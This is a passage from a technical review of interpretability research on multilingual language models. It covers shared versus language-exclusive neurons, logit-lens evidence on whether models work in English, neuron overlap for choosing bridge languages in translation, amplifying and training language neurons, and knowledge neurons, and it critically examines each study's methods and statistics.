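The 20 models are openly available and have between 0.5 billion and 9 billion weights. Six are Llama models, 11 are Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and three are Gemma models from Google. The languages are English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili. For each language, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from OSCAR, a large collection of web text. They measured the models' multilingual ability with MGSM, the mathematics test described earlier, and MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that human translators adapted from English.

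Shared neurons and the neurons exclusive to a language each make up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Removing either group seriously damaged the model, while removing the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity.

Within a series of models of similar size, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the shared neuron ratio rose along with multilingual ability, with an average correlation of 0.92. The Gemma models had the highest ratios and the best multilingual results.

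Each of these correlations rests on very few models. The 7-billion-weight Qwen series has three generations, and three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation of at least 0.92 about one time in eight. A high average over several series is less likely to be a coincidence. But newer models also have more training data and score better on most tests, so anything else that changes steadily from one generation to the next would correlate with multilingual ability.

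The effect of removal changed more dramatically. In early models such as LLaMA-1 and the Qwen1.5 series, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones did. (Chen and colleagues give the early models' scores as around 1, which by their formula means that a shared neuron did about 1.7 times as much damage as an exclusive one.)

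The older study had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that neurons common to all languages are not language-agnostic. In a Mistral chat model, Zhao and colleagues found that only 0.02% of neurons were language-related in every language they examined. They switched off the neurons of each non-English language, except those in the attention layers in the middle of the network. The average mathematics score in those languages fell from 26.3% to 18.3%, while the English score barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.2%. When they left the neurons common to all languages switched on, the non-English average was almost as low, at 18.7%.

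The two results may be compatible. The Mistral model is older than most of the 20 and isn't among them, and the important common neurons could be the ones that Zhao and colleagues left on in the middle attention layers. Still, the same kind of test can find neurons that are common to all languages but that a model hardly needs for mathematics.

### Training the two groups

Chen and colleagues also trained selected neurons in three Llama models, using 100,000 ordinary documents per language and no special reasoning material. The models had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and low, medium and high language-agnostic scores, respectively. The table shows each model's gain on MGSM, in percentage points, from training only the exclusive neurons. The last column gives the average change after training the same number of random neurons.

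| Model | Chinese | French | German | Thai | Swahili | Average | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.2 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.6 | +0.8 | +8.4 | +2.0 | +5.2 | +3.6 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +5.6 | +2.8 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 | −0.6 |

Training the shared neurons instead raised the average by 3.1 points in the 1B model and 5.7 in the 3B model. In the 8B model, it raised the French score by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.6 for the exclusive neurons. Chen and colleagues recommend training either group when the language-agnostic score is low, the shared neurons when it is medium, and the exclusive neurons when it is high, because by then further training does little to improve the shared neurons.

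The advantage over random neurons is fairly convincing, although some of the individual gains are not. Training random neurons raised the 3B model's German score by 6.0 points, so most of the 8.4-point gain in the table probably doesn't depend on which neurons the researchers trained. Training random neurons also accounts for 3.6 of the 7.6 points the 1B model gained in Swahili.

The recommendation has much less support. The experiment has only one model at each level, and the score rises with model size, so it can't separate the effects of score and size. The gap between training shared and exclusive neurons in the 1B model (3.1 against 4.2 points) is also small given how noisy MGSM scores are. Training the exclusive neurons gained about 4 points at every level, so it would have been a reasonable choice for all three models.

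Scores on MMMLU hardly changed, and the largest average gain, 1.7 points, came from training exclusive neurons in the 8B model. Chen and colleagues infer that training improved the models' reasoning more than their recall of facts. Alternatively, the models may have become better at writing in each language. MGSM requires a written solution, while MMMLU is multiple-choice and requires almost no writing, so training on ordinary Swahili documents could raise MGSM scores without improving reasoning.

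### From damage to abstract thought

Chen and colleagues argue that shared and exclusive neurons passed the same test, so they should be equally important if they have the same kind of function. If shared neurons are much more important, they must have a more fundamental function, such as reasoning or representing meaning.

But a shared neuron had to exceed the threshold in six languages, while an exclusive neuron may have exceeded it in only one. If the threshold is 1, a neuron that changes the output by 10 in every language is shared, but one that changes it by 1.1 in four languages and by 0.9 in the other two is exclusive, even if it does the same kind of work. As with BLOOMZ's all-shared neurons, the requirement favours neurons with large effects, and removing those will tend to do more damage.

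The neurons also had to pass on all 1,000 sentences in each language, which makes them unlikely to represent particular ideas. A neuron that responds to smallness in all six languages would fail, because most sentences have nothing to do with size. Neurons that respond to something found in every sentence, such as punctuation or the start of a text, could easily pass. So could the keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found, which a model needs to produce any usable output. If the shared group contains neurons like these, removing it would do enormous damage, whether or not the group has anything to do with thought.

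Chen and colleagues selected neurons in the same way in every model, so selection can't easily explain why the early models showed no such gap. Something seems to have changed between generations. Newer models may represent more content in a common form, as the researchers believe, or they may depend more heavily on a few neurons for processing text of any kind. Measuring each group's effect on perplexity doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

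Perplexity also exaggerates the gap, because it is an exponential function of the model's average error. Starting from a perplexity of 10, an increase of 1 in the error raises perplexity by about 17, while an increase of 5 raises it by about 1,470, or 86 times as much. Averaging across languages can also inflate the score. If shared neurons were 1,000 times as important as exclusive ones in Swahili and equally important in the other five languages, the score would be about 5.1, far above the threshold of 0.69.

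The word "exclusive" is also misleading, because a neuron that matters in English, Chinese, French, German and Thai but not in Swahili counts as exclusive in five languages. The exclusive group therefore contains many neurons that other studies would call shared, and the ratio depends heavily on whichever language overlaps least with the others.

For example, suppose each language has 1,000 language-related neurons, and all the languages except Swahili have 900 of them in common. If Swahili uses 300 of those 900, the model has 300 shared neurons and 700 exclusive ones per language, a ratio of 0.43. If a later model uses 600 of them for Swahili, the ratio rises to 1.5, although the overlap among the other five languages is unchanged. Such a rise would be good news for Swahili speakers but would not be evidence of a new form of thought. Chen and colleagues could check for it by reporting how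 many neurons Swahili shares with each of the other languages.

Finally, perplexity on web sentences doesn't measure reasoning. A model's perplexity could become very high because it can no longer spell or punctuate, and a model that can no longer solve problems could still predict ordinary text fairly well. A better test would be to remove the shared neurons in small steps and compare how much performance drops on reasoning tasks and on simpler tasks, such as copying a sentence.

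### Whether models work in English

Chen and colleagues present their results as evidence against the idea that language models "think in English", which researchers have debated since 2024. A model that converts a Swahili question into something close to English makes its English knowledge available to Swahili speakers, but may also bring in assumptions built into English. Knowledge can also transfer if the model uses a form that belongs to no language, perhaps with less of an English slant.

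Much of the evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. A transformer predicts the next token by multiplying its last internal vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to vectors from earlier layers, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on LLaMA-2. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur* ("flower"). The last layer gave the correct Chinese character, but intermediate layers gave the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In the largest model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

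- In layers 1 to 40, no language stood out.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

They proposed that LLaMA-2 works with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because most of the training text was English. They did not conclude that the model translates everything into English, since most of each vector in the middle phase pointed in directions that had little to do with predicting any token, and the logit lens couldn't detect what that part contained.

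In the same year, Zhao and colleagues made the stronger claim that models convert a question into English, reason in English using attention, draw on multilingual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, and convert the answer back. To test this, they switched off the neurons for German, Chinese or Spanish in different parts of the chat model Vicuna. Switching them off in the early layers lowered reading comprehension by about 8 points in those languages but only about 1 in English. In the middle layers, it lowered comprehension by about 15 points in those languages and 16 in English.

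They took the second result as a sign that the middle layers rely on English. But removing neurons there would also hurt every language if those layers used a shared representation that wasn't English. In Mistral, the same intervention lowered performance by 8.7 points in the other languages and 3.9 points in English, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words. They had four larger models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model wrote it. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained for more languages. Nouns and verbs were much more likely to appear in English than words such as "the" and "of",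 at least in Aya and Llama.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a steering vector to their activations, a direction that pushes a model towards a topic, such as the difference between its activations for "love" and "hate". Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. They conclude that the models select important words in a space centred on English. But the English vectors could also have worked better because models represent English text more accurately, which would give a cleaner direction for each topic.

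The language that appears in the middle layers depends on the training data. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that when questions were in Chinese, the middle and upper layers of LLaMA-2 contained mostly English words, while those of BLOOM contained a more varied mix. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese was the main language in the middle layers of a version of LLaMA with extensive further training on Chinese, whatever the language of the question.

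The appearance of a word in some language also does not show that the model is thinking in that language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a related technique to an audio model. With English recordings and English prompts, 52.6% of the leading words in its middle layers were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The Chinese words probably appear because the technique displays whichever word lies nearest to the concept the model holds, not because the model translates English speech into Chinese to understand it.

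### Probes that disagree

By September 2026 there was direct evidence that the language a model appears to use internally depends on the measuring technique. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three techniques to the same internal vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens found the most English. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, assigned more probability to the language of the task. The third technique, which groups the vectors into one cluster per language and checks which cluster a new vector resembles, did too. In two models with checkpoints from different stages of training, the clustering method and a decoding method seldom picked the same language, and their agreement hardly increased as training went on.

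Each technique is biased toward certain results. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it can hide an intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. The clusters come from texts in each language, so a vector that retains traces of the input language will tend to fall in that language's cluster. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known right answer to check the techniques against, and that their study can't determine which one, if any, is correct.

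Experiments that change a model's training or its activations avoid some of these problems. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on different mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down the computation of the feed-forward blocks into features, and scored each feature by how evenly it fired across languages, much as LAPE does for neurons.

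In the 12-layer models, features were most multilingual in the middle layers for every mixture. The same was true of a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. So a shared middle stage doesn't require English, or even a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call this an architectural property. That may be too strong, since their 4-layer models didn't show the pattern. The result is compatible with an English slant in models trained mostly on English.

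Activation patching provides causal evidence that meaning and language are partly separate. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used it to argue that models represent concepts independently of language. In a review of such work, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) explains that models determine the output language before the concept, and that an experimenter can change either one without changing the other.

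This evidence favours a middle position close to the one Wendler and colleagues proposed in 2024. Models trained mostly on English represent many concepts in a form that several languages share, but that form is closer to English than to other languages.

### Sharing in larger models and during training

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) supports this position with evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French and Chinese as well, although the new features had to be set to about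 six times their normal strength. English had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness were often more directly connected to English words than to words in other languages.

The researchers also measured the Jaccard similarity between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

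This is better evidence of shared meaning than the neuron counts in the 20 open models, because the features respond to particular ideas and the comparison accounts for features that are active on any text. However, the comparison covers only two models, and its result conflicts with the lower overlap that Stańczak and colleagues reported in larger encoder models.

The disagreement matters for explaining why sharing develops. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* follows models during training, which avoids comparing separate releases that differ in many ways besides age. It finds that neurons for the same concept in different languages increasingly coincide. The study attributes this to limited capacity, much as Stańczak and colleagues did for small models. If so, a larger model should share less, yet Anthropic found more sharing in the larger one. Longer training or more varied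 data might outweigh the effect of extra capacity.

Anthropic measured sharing only among English, French and Chinese, all of which have plenty of text. A larger model may therefore share more between English and Chinese without sharing more with Swahili.

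## Overlap between pairs of languages and its use in translation

Xu and colleagues measured neuron sharing for pairs that include languages with much less training text, such as Hebrew, Tagalog and Swahili, and tried to use it to improve translation. A model that translates poorly from Indonesian to Hebrew often does better if it translates through a third language, which they call a bridge. To help choose the bridge, they used overlap neurons, the feed-forward neurons that fire often in both languages of a pair. Using a bridge usually helped, but choosing it this way worked about as well as always using English.

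### Finding overlap neurons

The researchers ran 2,000 sentences, translated into every language, through LLaMA-3-8B and a 7-billion-weight Mistral chat model, and listed the neurons that fired most often in each language. They selected neurons by firing rate because LAPE discards most of the neurons that languages share.

Xu and colleagues needed a second kind of input to compare a language pair with possible bridges. A model that handles Swahili poorly may process a Swahili sentence with neurons for unfamiliar or garbled text, and an overlap based on those neurons would not reflect shared meaning. They therefore collected 100 word pairs per language pair that the model could already translate, and had it translate them in both directions. For example, they gave it the Indonesian word *api* ("fire") and asked for the Tagalog word. Bridges chosen with these word pairs raised LLaMA 3's translation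 accuracy by another 1.7 points on average, compared with bridges chosen with words from ordinary sentences.

### What a score near zero means

The similarity of languages $u$ and $v$ is the cosine between two lists of firing rates:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{f_u \cdot f_v}{\lVert f_u\rVert\,\lVert f_v\rVert}$$

Here $f_u$ contains the firing rates of the pair's overlap neurons on text in language $u$, and $f_v$ contains the rates of the same neurons in language $v$. These are some of the scores that Xu and colleagues report:

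| Pair | LLaMA 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic and Hebrew | 0.470 | 0.671 |
| Arabic and French | 0.479 | 0.398 |
| Arabic and Japanese | 0.492 | 0.398 |
| Arabic and Swahili | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| English and Hebrew | 0.047 | 0.217 |
| English and Swahili | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Spanish and Swahili | 0.000 | 0.070 |

The low scores that make English and Swahili seem to have almost nothing in common can't come from neurons that all fire often. If every overlap neuron fires on 50% to 100% of tokens in both languages, the lowest possible cosine is 0.8.

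In each model, the lowest score is exactly 0.000 and every language scores 1.000 with itself, so the researchers probably rescaled the cosines to fill the range from 0 to 1. Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions this step. If they did rescale, the score of 0.029 means only that English and Swahili are among the least similar pairs of the 15 languages. For example, if the original cosines ranged from 0.90 to 1, the cosine for English and Swahili would be about 0.903. Rescaling would also mean that scores from the two models aren't directly comparable.

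The cosine also doesn't measure how many overlap neurons there are. Two languages with a single neuron in common would score 1. Separate counts do show that Arabic shares more neurons with Hebrew than with Swahili.

A high score doesn't imply good translation either. Without a bridge, LLaMA 3 translated 56.9% of words correctly from English to Hebrew but only 47.0% from Arabic to Hebrew, although Arabic's score with Hebrew is ten times English's.

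### Relatedness and training data as causes of overlap

Scores are generally high within language families, especially among French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Xu and colleagues point out that in LLaMA 3, however, Arabic is closer to French than to Hebrew, a related language. They attribute this to the mix of languages in the training data.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two scores differ by only 0.009, Arabic is closer still to Japanese, and in Mistral Arabic is much closer to Hebrew than to French. The researchers also did not vary the training data. Their scale of language relationships is not very useful for comparing unrelated languages, because Chinese scores as closer to Finnish (0.479) than to Japanese (0.314), though all three belong to different families.

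Other studies find overlap between related languages. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, applied LAPE to 18 languages. Indonesian overlapped strongly with Malay, and Haitian Creole overlapped with French, from which it takes much of its vocabulary. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, report moderate overlap between Slovak and Slovenian and between Latvian and Lithuanian.

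*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) offers less direct evidence, because it measures overlap between two states of a model rather than between two languages. It compares which syntax neurons are active in a second language with and without priming in the first. The more similar the two languages, the more neurons were active in both conditions. Switching off these neurons reduced accuracy more than twice as much as switching off neurons that became active only with priming.

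Related languages also share words, which may explain part of the effect. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), models learned one language and then another. A preference for rules based on sentence structure carried over from each of four very different first languages. This transfer nearly vanished when the two languages had no tokens in common, but 1,000 shared tokens were enough to restore it late in training. The experiment measured transfer rather than neuron overlap, so it doesn't show that shared words cause the overlap.

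Rahmanisa and colleagues found that neurons for Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili overlap. The three languages are unrelated and come from different continents, but all have little training text. The researchers were surprised by the overlap and suggest that the shared neurons may be general ones.

Another possibility is that the neurons respond to text the models don't understand well. The word pairs in the bridge study were meant to avoid this problem, but the amplification study used ordinary sentences without checking whether the models understood them. If the neurons do respond to poorly understood text, the overlap is a sign of the models' weakness in Swahili, not a route by which knowledge reaches it. Script could also contribute, since all three languages use the Latin alphabet.

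This would not contradict Stańczak and colleagues' finding that overlap rises with training data. Two languages with plenty of text may share neurons that respond to content, while two with very little may share neurons that respond to unfamiliar text. These cases can't be distinguished by an overlap score alone.

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reviews earlier work on predicting, without using neurons, which language will transfer best to another. Closely related languages transfer well on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, but the amount of training text also matters, and no single feature reliably identifies the best source language.

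### Choosing a bridge language

The candidates were English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. For a pair such as Indonesian and Tagalog, the method works as follows:

1. Record the activations of the pair's overlap neurons while the model translates the 100 known word pairs in both directions.
2. For each candidate, record the activations of the neurons that fire often in that language but are neither overlap neurons of the pair nor on another language's list.
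3. In each middle layer (10 to 21 in LLaMA 3), measure how strongly the two groups of activations depend on each other.
4. Average over these layers and choose the candidate with the highest result.

The measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)$$

Usually, $K$ records how similar the first group's activations are for every pair of $n$ inputs, and $L$ does the same for the second group. $H$ subtracts the averages, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The result is high if inputs that produce similar activations in one group also do so in the other.

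In the simplest case, with one neuron in each group, HSIC is the square of the covariance between their activations. Suppose an overlap neuron's activations on four prompts are 1, 1, 3 and 3. If a French neuron's activations are 0, 0, 2 and 2, the two rise together and HSIC is 1. If the French neuron's activations are instead 0, 2, 0 and 2, HSIC is 0. Unlike covariance, more flexible versions of HSIC can also detect nonlinear relationships.

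Xu and colleagues compare each neuron with the whole other group and keep only the largest value in each direction, so one unusual neuron in either group can greatly affect a layer's score.

Using a bridge language requires no change to the model. To translate *matahari* from Indonesian to Tagalog through English, the model first translates it as "sun". It then produces the Tagalog word from a second prompt that contains both *matahari* and "sun".

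### Results on 15 language pairs

The main test used 1,000 words for each pair, with Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian or English as the source and Japanese, Hebrew, Tagalog or Swahili as the target. With the chosen bridge, average accuracy rose from 47.7% to 56.3% in LLaMA 3 and from 32.3% to 35.7% in Mistral.

Three of the pairs have English as the source, so English can't be their bridge. The table gives the average gain across the other 12 pairs, in percentage points, calculated from the results for each pair.

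| How the bridge is chosen | LLaMA 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Always English | +8.9 | +5.0 |
| Overlap neurons with HSIC | +9.8 | +4.1 |
| Jaccard similarity of the neuron lists | +8.4 | +2.4 |
| Similarity based on LAPE neurons | +8.9 | +3.5 |

The HSIC method beat English by 0.9 points in LLaMA 3 and lost to it by the same amount in Mistral. (Another table in the paper gives different Mistral scores for several pairs, which would put the gain at 4.7 points, still below English.)

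In both models, the difference comes entirely from pairs with Indonesian as the source. For LLaMA 3, the method chose English for nine of the 12 pairs. Its biggest success was choosing Spanish as the bridge from Indonesian to Hebrew, which raised accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 9.3 through English. In Mistral, the method's choice for that pair lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while English raised it by 2.2. One good result in one model isn't much evidence that overlap neurons can be used to find better bridge languages.

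English may have had an unfair advantage in this test. No dictionaries existed for these pairs, so Xu and colleagues built them by matching words that had the same English translation. This method favours words that keep their meaning when translated through English.

Still, the choice among well-supported languages didn't matter much. When the researchers replaced HSIC with cosine similarity, the method picked German for all 12 pairs in LLaMA 3, and the average gain was 8.0 points. But using Swahili as a bridge lowered accuracy in all five pairs they tried.

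Choosing a bridge language related to the source also did badly, lowering accuracy by about 2 points on average in both models. This is weak evidence against using related languages, because the bridges included Hebrew for Arabic and Tagalog for Indonesian, which the models handle poorly. A fairer test would compare related and unrelated bridges that a model handles equally well.

The gains were smallest for the languages that the models translated worst. With the HSIC method, translation into Hebrew improved by an average of 15.4 points in LLaMA 3, but translation into Swahili improved by only 2.4 points in LLaMA 3 and 1.4 in Mistral. Without a bridge, Mistral translated fewer than 10% of words into Swahili correctly, and a better bridge can't supply Swahili words that the model never learned.

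In the reading test, the passage was in the source language and the question and answer choices were in the target language. The model translated the passage into the bridge language before answering. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on average in LLaMA 3 and 4.5 in Mistral. Xu and colleagues don't report results on this test for always using English as the bridge. In LLaMA 3, the nine pairs with English as the bridge gained 6.2 points and the other six gained 5.8, so these results don't show that the choice of bridge mattered.

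These experiments support using a bridge language that the model knows well, but they provide little evidence that neuron overlap guides transfer, since always choosing English works about as well.

### Overwriting and amplifying activations

A more direct approach than choosing a bridge language is to change neurons' activations while the model runs. Studies of this approach have used language-specific neurons rather than overlap neurons.

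Mondal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo on English examples of an inference task. They then tested the models in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu while replacing the activations of the target language's neurons with a fixed value, such as each neuron's average on Wikipedia text in that language. If these neurons help the model use its English training in Hindi, keeping them at a typical Hindi level might raise the score.

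The largest accuracy gain in any setting was 0.6 points, for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo, and many settings lowered accuracy. Results on a question-answering test varied widely. With the average value in Llama 3.1, exact answers in Chinese rose from 56% to 61% for neurons selected for often having unusually high activations, but fell to 10% for neurons selected by LAPE. With the LAPE neurons, a score that gives partial credit fell much less, from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were probably close to correct.

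Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and also carry information the task requires. Setting a neuron to a fixed value would erase that information, because the neuron would have the same activation on every word.

Rahmanisa and colleagues used stronger activations in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They ran sentences in each language through the models, calculated each LAPE neuron's average activation for each sentence, and set the neuron to the highest of these averages. On average, the model's preference shifted from the answer in the original language toward the same answer in the target language in more than 90% of cases. This measure counts any shift, however small, so the models may have switched language less often.

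When the amplified neurons matched the language of the test, effects on other tasks were small. Average accuracy on a knowledge test rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the model, and average changes on two reasoning tests ranged from −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, by 3.4 to 7.2 points on one of the reasoning tests.

The effect of amplification is clearer in translation from English. The researchers used one prompt that named the target language and another that asked only for a translation into "the target language". These scores are for SeaLLMs-v3, a 7-billion-weight model built for Southeast Asian languages. They measure overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

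| Target language | Named, normal | Named, amplified | Not named, normal | Not named, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Haitian Creole | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Quechua | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When the prompt doesn't name French, amplifying the French neurons raises the score from almost zero to nearly the level reached by naming it. Amplification adds nothing if the prompt already names French, apparently because the neurons influence which language the model writes in, and the prompt has already set that. Translation into Swahili and Quechua stays poor in every column because the model has learned little of either language.

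There are exceptions. In the largest Gemma model, amplification raised the Swahili score from 12.2 to 14.9 even when the prompt named Swahili.

### Training a language's neurons on its own text

Gurgurov and colleagues changed the weights instead of the activations. They studied 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse-8B. In Llama, they used LAPE to select 1,150 to 6,020 feed-forward neurons for each language. They trained only these neurons' incoming and outgoing weights, 0.2% to 1% of the model, on up to 100 million tokens of text in the language.

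These are Llama's average scores over the 12 languages. The first four rows measure translation quality on two collections of text, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Before training | Language neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English, first collection | 28.8 | 31.4 | 31.0 |
| From English, first collection | 11.6 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Into English, second collection | 19.6 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
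| From English, second collection | 13.3 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 66.8 | 59.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 44.9 | 34.1 |

Training the language's own neurons raised the overall average from 29.6 to 33.0, while training random ones raised it only to 29.9. The choice of neurons hardly affected translation, where the four scores rose by an average of 4.0 points with language neurons and 3.7 with random ones. The advantage of language neurons came from the last two tests, where training random neurons lowered scores considerably. Training random neurons also lowered the average on general tests, such as common sense and factual knowledge, from 63.1 to 58.8, while training language neurons left it at 63.0.

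So language-specific neurons seem to be a relatively safe place to store new text, probably because other abilities depend on them less. Their position may also matter, since most of them are in the upper layers, whereas the random neurons came evenly from all layers. A control with random neurons from the same layers would show how much the LAPE selection contributes.

Training the whole model made it much worse, with an overall average of 11.9. This comparison isn't very informative, because the fully trained model scored 22.3% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The training settings were probably unsuitable for the full model.

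The languages with the least text tended to gain the most. Maltese improved by 21.5 points in Aya and 17.7 in Mistral Nemo, while Slovak improved by only 2.1 in Aya. A few languages got worse, such as Slovenian, which fell by 2.4 points in Mistral Nemo.

The results of the three studies differ mainly because the studies trained the models on different data, or not at all. Mondal and colleagues used only English task examples and tested whether the skill would carry over to other languages. Rahmanisa and colleagues did no training, so amplification could only bring out what the model already knew. Gurgurov and colleagues trained on a large amount of text in the target language. Their gains show that models can learn Maltese from Maltese text by updating a few neurons, but they don't show that knowledge of English transfers to Maltese.

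Technical choices may have widened the gap. Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers along with the selected neurons, and their learning rate for the inference task was a hundred times lower than the subnetwork study's. The tests also differed, since choosing one of three labels requires far less writing in the target language than translating into it does.

None of the three studies trained neurons chosen because they were shared with English, although the subnetwork study by Gurgurov and colleagues may have included some by accident. They calculated LAPE over 12 languages that did not include English, so a neuron that fires often in both Maltese and English could count as a Maltese neuron. Some of the improvement may have come from training such neurons.

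## Neurons that hold the same fact in several languages

The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. A model may complete that sentence correctly in English, in Chinese (where the city is 多多马) and in Swahili (*Mji mkuu wa Tanzania ni Dodoma*). It could use one record of the fact for all three languages, or it could have learned the fact separately from documents in each language. Which neurons fire is, by itself, a poor guide to which of these is true. In the capital-city prompts that Wang and colleagues used, for example, a neuron that fired in every language may have been responding to the word "capital" rather than to the country. Most researchers who study single facts therefore look for knowledge neurons, which are feed-forward neurons whose activation makes the correct answer more probable.

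### Assigning a fact to neurons

The usual method is integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the probability of "Dodoma" would change if a neuron's activation rose slightly. For an important neuron, this can be close to zero if the probability has already levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the gradients along the whole path from a baseline activation $w'$ to the actual activation $\bar{w}$:

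$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = (\bar{w} - w') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(w' + \alpha(\bar{w} - w')\big)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

$P$ is the probability of the correct answer. Since the formula varies only one neuron, the neuron's attribution equals the change in $P$ from the start of the path to its end. If raising the activation from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "Dodoma" from 0.3 to 0.7, the attribution is 0.4.

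Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, applied this method to English and Chinese. For each language, they kept the neurons whose attribution score exceeded a set fraction of the highest score. They call the neurons kept for both languages language-independent knowledge neurons. The table shows how this would work with three languages, invented scores and a threshold of half the highest score.

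| Neuron | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Neurons A and B pass the threshold in English and Swahili, and neurons A and C pass in Chinese, so only A is language-independent. With a single threshold of 0.2 for all languages, no neurons would pass in Chinese or Swahili.

The intersection shrinks as languages are added, partly because of measurement error. If a truly shared neuron has an 80% chance of appearing on each list, it will appear on two lists 64% of the time but on seven lists only 21% of the time. A relative threshold also guarantees that every list contains at least one neuron, even if the model doesn't know the fact. The experimenter supplies the correct answer, so a model that completes the Swahili sentence with "Nairobi" will still have "knowledge neurons" for Dodoma.

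### The first results, in English and Chinese

Chen and colleagues studied m-BERT and m-GPT, a text-generating model that covers 61 languages. They suppressed or amplified a fact's neurons and divided the average change in that fact's probability by the average change for an unrelated fact. Their score is the sum of the ratios for suppression and amplification, so a score of 2 means that the neurons affect their own fact no more than an unrelated one.

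| Neurons changed | m-BERT, English | m-GPT, English | m-BERT, Chinese | m-GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested language's own | 4.04 | 5.60 | 10.29 | 7.86 |
| The other language's | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Language-independent | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Both languages' in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Changing the neurons found in one language hardly affected the same fact in the other. Changing the language-independent neurons worked much better in Chinese, but in English the effect was only slightly more specific than chance. Changing both languages' neurons in turn worked better than changing the language-independent ones in English, but worse in Chinese. The evidence for a store of facts that "transcends language", as the paper puts it, therefore comes almost entirely from the Chinese results.

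Chen and colleagues' experiment only turned neurons up or down and never wrote in a new answer, although they describe replacing a wrong capital with Dodoma in every language at once. The score they call an editing success rate is therefore not the share of edits that succeeded.

They also found pairs of neurons that can stand in for each other. Suppressing either one barely affects the model's recall of the fact, but suppressing both impairs it. Models trained on a single language have such pairs too, so the two neurons aren't simply copies of the fact for different languages.

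### Edits made in English and tested in six other languages

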